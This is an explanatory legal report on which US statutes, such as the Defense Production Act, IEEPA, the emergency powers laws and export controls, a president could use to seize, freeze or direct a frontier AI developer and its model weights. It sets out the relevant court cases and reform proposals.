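# Legal powers beyond the Defense Production Act for seizing or directing a US AI developer

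## What the government might want from an AI developer, and where its power would come from

The United States has no law written for taking over or directing an AI company, but a president could try to apply many older statutes to a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Congress wrote most of these statutes with wars, embargoes, atomic research or telephone networks in mind. The best known is the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law on industrial mobilization. Others govern sanctions, exports, patents, classified information, communications, the compulsory purchase of property and federal contracting. They differ in what triggers them, which official decides, what the company must do, and whether the government has to pay.

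Mostly scenario writers discussed this subject until early 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the military use of its Claude models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay published a few months later, argues that "nationalization" poorly describes what is at stake. Governments want custody of a system, a say over its release, control over who gets access, and the final decision when company and state disagree. Taking over the whole company is the most extreme option. American law fits this view, since nearly all the relevant statutes apply to particular things or acts rather than to a company as such.

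### What there is to take or direct

The most portable asset is the model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission, monitoring or terms of use. Copying the weights costs almost nothing and leaves the developer with the original, so an agency could take a copy and the company would still be in business. But the copy would soon be out of date, because developers replace their best models every few months.

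Besides the weights, running a model takes many chips, software that filters requests and logs use, and engineers on call. The Cairo Review essay cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Such an agency would probably lose more from a cut-off, or from a change in the company's usage rules, than it would gain from owning the weights.

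AI developers rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies, so an order to seize or direct the machines may have to go to the cloud company. Cloud companies can also be a source of information for the government. According to public reporting, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud arm, alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the publicly available version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

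The government might also want the staff's unwritten know-how, such as which training runs failed and why, how to keep a run on many thousands of chips stable, and what a strange result probably means. A court can make a company surrender documents but not this know-how, and the staff who have it can resign. The staff are therefore the hardest thing on this list to take, and over a year or two perhaps the most valuable.

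Finally, the government might want to decide whether a model is released, when, to whom, and with what safeguards. Anthropic itself held Mythos back from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. In the Fable 5 episode, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to a model that its developer had judged ready. According to the Cairo Review, the episode exposed but did not resolve the question of who has the authority to settle such a disagreement.

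### Four kinds of order

Whatever the government is after, its order to a developer will take one of four forms, or some mixture of them.

- An order to hand over makes the company transfer something it has, such as a copy of the weights, a building full of chips, test results or internal records.
- An order to do makes the company perform work. It might have to serve the government ahead of other customers, adapt a model for a classified network, or switch off a safeguard.
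- An order to stop forbids an act: releasing a model, exporting its weights, selling to a certain customer, starting a training run.
- An order to keep silent forbids disclosure, whether of a research result, of a weakness in a model, or of the order itself.

Real demands combine these kinds of demand. An agency that took a model's weights would probably also want the developer to keep quiet about it, and would soon need to order the engineers to help. The legal powers tend to be harder to combine. Export rules let the Commerce Department stop a transfer abroad but don't give it a copy of what it stopped. A patent secrecy order bars the inventor from disclosing an invention but doesn't hand the invention to the government.

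The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally fair market value, when it takes private property for public use, but the government usually pays nothing when it only forbids something. An order to do something also depends more on cooperation than an order to stop or keep silent, because people can work slowly, badly or not at all.

The Cairo Review essay expects Washington to increase its control in stages. It would begin with visibility (reports, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters), go on to conditional permission (gated deployments, limits on releasing weights), and then move to what the essay calls operational integration, with classified development and government-directed capacity. Outright nationalization would follow only if all that failed, or after a crisis. The government would therefore order a developer first to hand over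 information, then to stop or do certain things, and last to hand over the company. This is one essayist's forecast, but it is plausible because a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law. Still, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence.

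### What the Defense Production Act still does

The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government order companies to do things. Under Title I the president can make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, and can also, at least on paper, allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III pays for new industrial capacity with loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII includes a power to make companies hand over information, but only information, by regulation or subpoena. Title II of the original act let the president requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, recounts that Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII in 1953 and let the requisition power expire. The remaining powers are temporary, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, then to September 30, and most recently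 to December 11. The latest extension is one line in the stopgap spending bill in the Congressional Record (2026), which became law in early September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. On November 30, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell 2026) reported that Congress still had no successor to that bill. The act is therefore in force in the first days of December 2026, with about a week left before it expires.

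If the Defense Production Act lapses, the four sections that the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists as permanent will survive, but none of them lets a president place a priority order. They cover limits on wage and price controls, legal protection for companies that obey the act, voluntary agreements among companies, and the review of foreign investment.

Washington has already used the Defense Production Act on AI developers once. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the act's information-gathering power to make them report on their training runs, who held the model weights and how securely, and the results of adversarial safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a paper from when the order was in force, described the main public arguments against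 the order's legality as weak. It also described this use of the power as unusual, because earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time, while this one had no end date.

The survey expresses more doubt about expansive readings of Title I. The text might support giving the government priority access to cloud computing in a crisis, and perhaps even a crude licensing scheme, with the Commerce Department allocating chips only to developers that met its conditions. The Institute for Law & AI calls such a scheme unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. During the pandemic, agencies used Title I as intended, to get masks and ventilators made, but there is little record of its use to make a company stop doing something.

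The president must also find that the material is "scarce and critical" and that the government has no other way to meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Computing capacity could meet that test, but model weights fit it badly because anyone who has them can copy them at will.

### Why a president needs a statute

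A president might claim the power to act without a statute. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein 2025) points out that the Constitution contains no express emergency powers for the president. Modern presidents have nonetheless claimed inherent ones, and the Supreme Court has given little guidance on whether they exist or how far they go. The leading case is still *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

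In the spring of 1952, American troops were fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for April 9 after months of failed bargaining. President Harry Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. Hours before the strike, he ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as operating managers for the United States, and little changed on the shop floor. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, and the Supreme Court did the same on June 2, by six votes to three.

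Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes then allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government conceded that it had not met them. One was the Defense Production Act, whose requisition title was still in force. The government's lawyers called the act's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. Black also held that the president's command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property at home to keep production going. The government returned the mills to their owners, and the strike went ahead.

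Later courts have leaned less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential acts by where Congress stands:

- With the express or implied authorization of Congress, the president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on circumstances more than on theory.
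- Against the express or implied will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". The act stands only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided other ways to deal with the problem and Truman had not used them.

If a president ordered a developer to hand over its weights without citing a statute, the developer's lawyers would argue that the order went against Congress's will, because Congress once gave presidents a requisition power and took it away in 1953. The government's lawyers would answer that letting a title expire is not the same as voting against it, and that the case falls in the "zone of twilight," where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The developer seems to have the stronger argument, because the justices in the 1952 steel case gave so much weight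 to Congress's rejection of an amendment, but no court has decided the question. Winning might also help the developer less than it helped the steel companies, which got their mills back intact after eight weeks. A judge can order an agency to delete the weights, but it is much harder to be sure that every copy is gone or to undo what the agency learned by running the model.

So the government's lawyers will look for a statute, and the dispute will be over what its words cover. Under the major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear authorization from Congress, not just general or ambiguous language, to exercise a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a federal plan to shift power generation away from coal. A president who cites a statute can still lose because of its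 wording, as Trump did over tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026).

### How a national emergency works

Some of the laws that matter for AI are always available, including export controls, patent secrecy and the Atomic Energy Act. Others can be used only after the president declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The most important of these is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions. Congress passed the 1976 act after a Senate committee found about 470 emergency provisions in federal law and four emergencies still in effect, the oldest from 1933. The procedure has five steps.

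1. The president declares an emergency, by proclamation or executive order. The act does not define the word, and no vote of Congress comes first.
2. The president names the provisions of law that the government will use. A declaration by itself unlocks nothing until the president has done this, but the naming can come in a later order.
3. The president sends the declaration to Congress at once and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal. Reports to Congress on what the emergency is costing follow every six months.
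4. The emergency ends on its first anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days before, publishes a notice continuing it. The same applies each year after that.
5. The president can end it at any time. Congress can end it by joint resolution, which goes to the president for signature or veto like any bill.

The fifth step is weaker than Congress meant it to be. The 1976 text let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled out that kind of provision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and two years later Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. It now takes two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. In 2019 Congress tried to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the tallies against the president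 as 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate, majorities too small to override a veto. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023 by a joint resolution that President Biden signed.

Presidents routinely renew national emergencies. Roughly fifty were in force in 2026. Most of them support sanctions, and the oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. A guide by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists 136 statutory provisions that become available in a national emergency, up from 123 in its earlier count. Few of them are relevant to an AI developer, and each has its own conditions. Federal law also provides for other kinds of emergency, as the background memo for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Never-Ending Emergencies* hearing notes. Natural disasters and public health emergencies fall under separate statutes with their own triggers.

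A president who wanted to act on AI might not need to declare a new emergency, because a president can name the statutes in a later order and so attach new measures to an existing emergency. Two are obvious candidates. President Obama declared one in April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad, originally to freeze the property of the people responsible. President Trump declared the other in May 2019 over the supply chain for information and communications technology. The 2019 emergency allows the Commerce Department to block transactions in technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct.

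Trump used the 2015 emergency this way in January 2021, when he told Commerce to write rules making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The rules Commerce proposed in January 2024 would also require reports on foreigners who rented computers to train large AI models. Both emergencies rest on a foreign threat, however, which limits the orders they can support. The 2015 declaration would easily support an order to stop foreign hackers from using an American model, but not an order to hand over the model's weights because the Pentagon wants them.

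### Review by courts, and proposals for reform

Courts have been reluctant to ask whether a declared emergency is real. In the litigation over the border wall, a federal district judge in Washington held in 2020 that this was a political question that courts could not answer. The same year, the federal appeals court in California considered a narrower question, whether the military construction law Trump had invoked covered the wall, and held that it did not. If a developer fighting an emergency order attacked the declaration itself, it would probably fail. Its best argument would be the one the California plaintiffs made, that the statute does not authorize what the government is doing.

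That leaves presidents a good deal of room at the first step. Goitein finds surprisingly little abuse of emergency powers before 2019, with the notable exception of some uses of IEEPA, and calls Trump's use of these powers unprecedented. An article in Lawfare, a national-security law publication, cites the 2025 energy emergency, in which the administration declared that the country was short of energy while obstructing new wind power. The article treats this as a sign that the aim was to get around environmental statutes. On the right, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) warns that the next president, whoever it is, will inherit these powers and almost certainly expand them.

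The reform with the most support in Congress would end an emergency after 30 days unless both houses voted to approve it. Committees in both chambers approved bills on that model in 2024, but Congress has not enacted one. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* proposes a two-year cap on any presidential declaration. Another bill, H.R. 7688, would amend the Defense Production Act itself. It would extend the act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. At present the president can place these orders without any such declaration, after judging them necessary or appropriate for the national defense and making the findings on scarcity and civilian disruption that the act requires. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, and as of August 2026 the Congressional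 Research Service knew of no Senate companion. The change would protect an AI developer less than it seems to, because a president can declare an emergency with a signature. Versions of the 30-day bills also exempt emergencies that rest on IEEPA alone, and IEEPA is the emergency statute that a president would be most likely to use against an AI company.

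## Sanctions law: the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) descends from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a First World War law on commerce with Germany and its allies. As Casey, Rennack and Elsea recount in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024), Congress extended the 1917 act to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s, and presidents came to use it for purposes far from war, such as deterring gold hoarding and taxing imports. Congress wrote IEEPA in 1977 to rein this in, keeping a peacetime power but limiting it to threats from abroad and property with a foreign connection. According to the House committee's report on the bill, the new law left out four powers that presidents had under the old one: taking title to foreign property, regulating purely domestic transactions, regulating gold and bullion, and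 seizing records.

Presidents have still used IEEPA often, declaring 69 emergencies under it by January 2024. They used it at first against foreign governments and later also against terrorists, hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court. An American AI developer would be an unusual target, and whether the act could be used against one depends on its exact wording.

### The trigger, the verbs and the foreign interest

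A president can use the act only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* chapter, the president must declare a national emergency over that threat, may not use the powers for any other purpose, and must make a new declaration for a new threat. This limits how far a president can base AI measures on an existing emergency, such as the one over foreign cyberattacks.

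The act requires an order to "deal with" the threat. A developer might do better to argue that the order fails this requirement than to dispute the emergency itself, which judges seldom second-guess. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade held that some of Trump's tariffs failed this test because they pressured foreign governments without dealing directly with the drug trafficking behind the emergency. The Supreme Court later rejected the tariffs on another ground and did not decide this question.

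Once an emergency is in force, IEEPA lets the president investigate, block (while an investigation runs), regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit almost anything a person can do with property, including holding, using, transferring and exporting it. The power to prohibit supports an order to stop, while the power to "direct and compel" could support an order to do something or hand something over. That second power makes IEEPA potentially stronger than a statute that only restricts.

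The main limit is that a foreign country or foreign national must have "any interest" in the property. Both the property's owner and the person who receives the order can be American. The Act clearly covers a developer's contract with a Japanese bank, but it does not cover weights on the developer's own servers in Oregon with no foreign claim on them, however serious the emergency.

The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section also lets the president require reports under oath about any covered transaction or foreign interest in property, along with contracts, letters and other records. A developer could therefore have to disclose who its foreign customers are and what they bought. Counting model weights as a "record" would be a very strained reading. The section also protects people who obey, so a developer that cut off a foreign customer on the government's orders would not be liable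 for breaking the contract.

The president usually delegates these powers. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most sanctions, while the Commerce Department handles many technology measures. A violation can cost a company $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

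### Freezing and confiscating

Under sanctions law, to "block" property is to freeze it. The owner keeps title but cannot sell, move, spend or use the property without a Treasury license. The government normally pays the owner nothing. *When does a sanction become a seizure?*, by the cryptocurrency policy research group Coin Center, gives the government's usual reasons: a block is temporary, the owner can apply for a license, and takings law generally tolerates temporary or partial losses of this kind.

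Confiscation is a separate power with much narrower conditions. Congress added it in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities that involve the United States, or after a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it. The property must belong to a foreign person, organization or country that the president determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. Title then passes to whichever agency or person the president names. President George W. Bush used this power on March 20, 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, to transfer to the Treasury the frozen American accounts of the Iraqi government, its central bank and other state bodies.

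Even in wartime, this clause would not let an agency take an American company's weights, because it covers only property *of* a foreign person. The freezing power is broader and covers property in which a foreign person has any interest. The clause also weakens any claim that presidents could already take title to property by "directing and compelling" its transfer, since Congress would have had little reason to add the clause if they could. Congress seems to have still believed that presidents lacked this power in April 2024, when it passed a separate law to let the president confiscate Russian state assets that the Treasury had frozen two years earlier.

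### How the act reached American charities

The best evidence of what IEEPA can do to an American organization comes from a group of Muslim charities, all incorporated in the United States, whose assets the Treasury froze after September 11. The government accused them of supporting terrorism abroad.

On December 14, 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity with operations in about 25 places abroad, while agents searched its headquarters. The charity argued that an American corporation owns its own property, so no foreign national could have an interest in it. Judge Frank Easterbrook rejected this argument for the federal appeals court in Chicago in *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002). He agreed that foreign board members or shareholders do not make an American corporation foreign. But he read the act as concerned with beneficial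 interests rather than bare legal title, so the court had to ask how the assets could be controlled and used. Otherwise, he reasoned, al-Qaeda could have protected its money by setting up a company in Delaware. Global Relief spent its funds for the benefit of people abroad, which was enough of a foreign interest to bring the funds within the act.

Judge Richard Cudahy agreed with the result but warned that an "interest" might be tenuous in some cases. An AI developer would be one of them. A charity holds money to give it away, so if the recipients are foreign, it is easy to say they have a beneficial interest in it. A developer holds model weights to sell access to them and keep the profit, and getting answers from the model does not obviously give foreign customers an interest in it.

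The Treasury has nonetheless won with a very broad definition of an interest in property. On December 4, 2001, it froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, which Judge Gladys Kessler called the country's largest Muslim charity. The foundation argued that Hamas, the Palestinian group it was accused of funding, had no legally enforceable claim on its money. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington held that no such claim was necessary and accepted the Treasury's definition of an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect." In its *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* brief, the Justice Department also cited regulations that let a blocked organization apply for licenses or ask the Treasury to reconsider.

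Courts have demanded more of the government on procedure, though slowly. Judge Easterbrook held that the government need not give notice or a hearing before a freeze, because an owner with advance warning could move the assets abroad. The owner could seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims only if the freeze later proved invalid.

KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, waited a long time for any kind of hearing. In *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio describes how the Treasury froze about $1 million on February 19, 2006, under the power to block property during an investigation. The charity's lawyer objected by letter in April, but the Treasury did not acknowledge the letter until May 2007, when it announced a provisional finding that KindHearts was a terrorist organization. The Treasury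 then "misplaced" a submission with 1,369 pages of supporting evidence. For more than two years, it refused to let KindHearts pay lawyers from the charity's frozen money.

Judge James Carr ruled for the charity in August 2009. As he recalled in *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2010), the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by freezing the assets without a warrant based on probable cause, and it had relied on unconstitutionally vague criteria. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development v. Paulsen* lists two further violations: the failure to give notice and an opportunity to respond, and the restrictions on paying lawyers. KindHearts still dissolved under the settlement that the Charity & Security Network describes, after paying its debts and giving what remained to approved charities.

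The Al Haramain case matters more to AI developers because it would bind federal trial courts in California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters. The Treasury froze the assets of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon in February 2004. The federal appeals court for the western states, which include California, upheld the foundation's designation as a terrorist organization but found two constitutional violations. First, the Treasury had not given the foundation adequate notice of its reasons or taken reasonable steps to reduce the unfairness of relying on secret evidence, such as providing an unclassified summary. Second, it had frozen the assets without the warrant it needed. The court held that the lack of notice had not changed the outcome, and it left the remedy for the missing warrant to the trial judge.

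### Identity checks for cloud customers

IEEPA's most direct use in AI so far is the rule for cloud providers that Commerce proposed in January 2024. Providers would have to verify their foreign customers' identities, keep records on them, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. They would also have to report any transaction with a foreign entity that could lead to the training of an advanced AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. The Institute for Law & AI found this much less controversial than the Biden administration's use of the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their models.

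The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, and none seems to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the call for reports on AI training, but left his own 2021 order on identity checks in place, so Commerce could still finish that part of the rule. The checks fit the act well because the provider's duty to carry them out would attach to its dealings with foreigners. A rule that made providers check their American customers would not have that foreign connection.

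### What the tariff ruling changed

On February 20, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the act. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the act's long list of powers mentions neither tariffs nor duties, and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. In the act's almost fifty years, no earlier president had claimed that it authorized tariffs, which the Court took as strong evidence that it did not.

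The six justices disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine to reach this result. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it and refused to exempt emergencies or, at least where tariffs are concerned, foreign affairs. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. Del Terzo (2026) argues in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* that the decision could affect delegated powers well beyond trade but leaves the doctrine's future unsettled.

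One sentence in the part of the opinion that all six joined could help the government against an AI developer. In it, Roberts wrote that each of the nine verbs authorizes a distinct action in sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". His examples were conventional, such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, and the outcome did not depend on how far such control could go. Still, government lawyers would certainly quote the phrase, because every large AI developer sells abroad.

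The ruling helps developers less than it might seem to. Tariffs failed because they were not on the statute's list of powers, but the list does include "direct and compel", "transfer" and "use". A developer would therefore have to rely on the foreign-interest requirement and the lack of any precedent for such an order, rather than simply repeat the importers' argument. The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine would probably look hard at a novel claim of power, but the developer would need at least two more votes.

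The act is still used in more conventional ways. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) invoked it on August 26 to protect the electricity grid. According to Willrich's *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (2026), the order allows the energy secretary to prohibit transactions with foreign entities that pose a national security risk. A president could issue a similar order about AI, and the tariff ruling would give a developer little help in challenging it if the order covered only foreign transactions.

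### Information and personal communications

A president cannot use the act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value. A president also cannot use it to restrict the import or export of information and informational materials. Congress added the exemption for informational materials in 1988 with publications, films and records in mind, and widened it in 1994 to "any information" in any format or medium.

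In 2020, two judges applied these exemptions to restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Trump had ordered the restrictions under the 2019 emergency over communications technology, and Commerce then prohibited American companies from offering the app for download or providing the technical services that kept it running. TikTok sued in Washington, and three people who made videos for a living sued in Philadelphia. The government argued in both cases that it was regulating business services, not the videos themselves. In *TikTok v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols found that the restrictions probably regulated informational materials indirectly. Judge Wendy Beetlestone reached the same conclusion in *Marland v. Trump*.

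Nichols also relied on the exemption for personal communications. The government argued that the exemption did not apply because users transferred something of value to TikTok by being on the app. Nichols replied that this reading would erase the exemption, since every communications company benefits from having users. Both decisions were preliminary, and President Biden withdrew the order in June 2021 before an appeals court ruled. When Congress wanted TikTok sold or banned in 2024, it passed a new statute.

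Software made to order may fall outside the exemption for informational material. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer in Pennsylvania, sold Iranian companies a program called ChemPlan, which helped chemical producers plan their operations. A jury convicted him of violating sanctions, and he argued on appeal that the program was informational material. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the conviction. It accepted a Treasury rule that the exemption covers only material already complete at the time of the transaction, which excluded software that Amirnazmi adapted and supported for each customer. But the court deferred to the Treasury's reading of the statute, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so another court might now read the exemption more broadly.

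These cases suggest that whether the exemption applies depends on how a developer supplies its model. A developer that posts finished weights for anyone to download has the best claim, because the file is complete before anyone receives it and a long list of numbers is information in the ordinary sense. The government would answer that weights work more like a machine part than a publication, because nobody can learn much by reading them. No court has decided the question, and the Institute for Law & AI treats it as open. A model that a developer trains to order for a foreign client looks much more like ChemPlan.

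The case for exempting paid access over the internet as informational material is weaker. The weights never leave the developer's servers, and the model writes each answer after the customer asks, so on the Treasury's reading the material doesn't yet exist when the customer subscribes. A paid subscription also involves a transfer of value, which rules out the exemption for personal communications. The TikTok decisions give some support for an exemption, because they protected a service on which people constantly post new material. But they may apply less to a model, because its customers are mostly buying work rather than exchanging messages and videos with other people, as TikTok's users do.

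The exemption for information covers only imports and exports, so it would not protect a developer from an order to hand its weights to an agency inside the United States. The exemption also excludes some exports that were already controlled under two sections of an older export law. Congress repealed those sections in 2018 without updating the reference, leaving room to dispute which controlled exports are still excluded.

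### A developer with a foreign state among its shareholders

Anthropic has foreign customers and at least one foreign state among its investors. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, co-led a $30 billion investment round in February 2026 that valued the company at $380 billion. The round's investors together bought about 8% of the company, so GIC bought less than that. Suppose a president declared an emergency over a threat connected with Singapore. Nothing suggests that one would, but the legal steps would be the same for a fund from any other country.

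The Treasury could easily freeze GIC's shares in Anthropic because they belong to a foreign state. It could also stop the fund from voting or collecting dividends, and forbid it to buy more shares. Anthropic would have an inactive shareholder but could otherwise operate as usual.

The president could also restrict sales to customers in Singapore. Each customer has an interest in its contract, its prepaid balance and any model that Anthropic has adapted for it. An order could ban these sales or allow them under license, with conditions on security or use. Anthropic's best defense would be the exemption for information, but that defense looks weak for paid access.

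Freezing the weights would be much harder. Government lawyers would argue that a shareholder has an indirect interest in everything a company owns, and that the Treasury's definition includes indirect interests. Anthropic's lawyers would answer that a shareholder owns shares and not the company's assets, as the Supreme Court held under a different statute in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). Easterbrook's test also favors the company, because a small investor neither controls the weights nor decides how to use them. So does the Treasury's practice of automatically treating a company as blocked only if sanctioned persons own at least half of it. If one small foreign holding were enough, the act would reach the property of almost every large American company, which a court would probably not accept.

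A copy of the weights on a Singaporean company's server would be easier to freeze, as would a customer's right to its own version of a model. Freezing either would not stop Anthropic from using the original model.

The Treasury could do far more damage by sanctioning the developer itself, as it did the charities. The 2015 cyber order covers those who provide technological support for serious attacks from abroad. To use it against a developer, the Treasury should need much better evidence than some foreign hackers' misuse of a model, and it would still have to show a foreign interest in the property it froze. But it can freeze assets while it investigates, before a judge has weighed any evidence. KindHearts continued to exist on paper through three years of such a freeze. A company with thousands of employees and enormous computing bills might not last a month, so it would have a strong reason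 to accept almost any conditions, possibly including access to its models, in return for a license to keep operating. Apart from the foreign-interest test, the main obstacle to this is the warrant requirement in the western states.

An order to give the weights to an agency would have some support in the words "direct and compel" and "transfer". It would also have a partial precedent in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order that made American banks transfer frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. But those assets belonged to Iran, whereas Anthropic owns its weights. The company could also point out that Congress left the power to take title out of the act in 1977 and in 2001 restored it only for the property of foreign enemies. The government might reply that it wanted a copy and that Anthropic would keep its title.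 That would answer the point about title, but the government would still need to show a foreign interest in the weights, and the company would probably win.

### Vetting models through foreign sales

In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration considered a review system that would give the government first access to powerful new models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) looked for a statute that could make such a system mandatory. They spent only a couple of sentences on IEEPA, arguing that using it to put American companies through a government review would require a stretched interpretation that courts would probably reject. They proposed voluntary testing before release instead.

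The Institute for Law & AI had been more open to the idea two years earlier. It suggested that the government could create a partial licensing system by regulating foreign transactions, if courts read the exemptions narrowly. Such a system might require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, and foreign developers to follow security rules before selling in the United States.

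The two views conflict less than they appear to. Ball and Frazier are surely right that the act does not authorize a rule barring American companies from releasing a model to Americans until an agency has tested it. Such a rule would regulate domestic transactions, which Congress deliberately left out of the act. A testing requirement that applied only to foreign sales has a much better basis in the text, because the customer would have the foreign interest the act requires and the act expressly mentions licenses. It could also achieve much of what a general rule would, since few developers would want to launch a model for Americans alone and most would therefore have it tested before releasing it anywhere.

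A court might strike down such a scheme for that reason if the evidence showed that the foreign sales were a pretext for controlling releases at home. The government would also have to explain how testing an American product addressed a foreign threat. That would be easiest if the tests checked whether a model could help foreign hackers attack American networks, and hardest if they were part of a general safety review. If the government only wants to keep a model away from certain countries or customers, the Commerce Department can use export controls, which don't require a declared emergency.

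## Export controls on models, weights and foreign staff

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Until 2026, the act affected AI developers mostly through limits on the sale of advanced chips. On June 12, 2026, Commerce used it against two of Anthropic's models, and the company took both offline for all users worldwide. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times, described the action as the government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

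### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, apply to "items", which include goods, software and technology. The act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, a program or another technology. The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary", as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. They define "required" narrowly, to cover only information that is peculiarly responsible for a controlled product's performance.

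Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The Commerce Department publishes a list of sensitive items, each with its own code. Exporters can send most unlisted items abroad without a license unless the regulations restrict the recipient or the use.

Sending an item out of the United States is an export, whether it goes by ship or as a file. The rules also cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another and "in-country transfers" between users in the same foreign country. A sale between two American companies within the United States is not an in-country transfer.

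The deemed-export rule applies inside the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The company may therefore need a license to share a design with one of its own employees. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the rule covers an engineer on a work visa but not one with a green card. If the engineer on a visa was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen, the release counts as an export to Canada.

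Two limits on this rule matter for AI. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. The foreign person must also actually receive the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that in 2016 BIS declined to treat every brief look at an item, or every case of potential access to technology, as a release.

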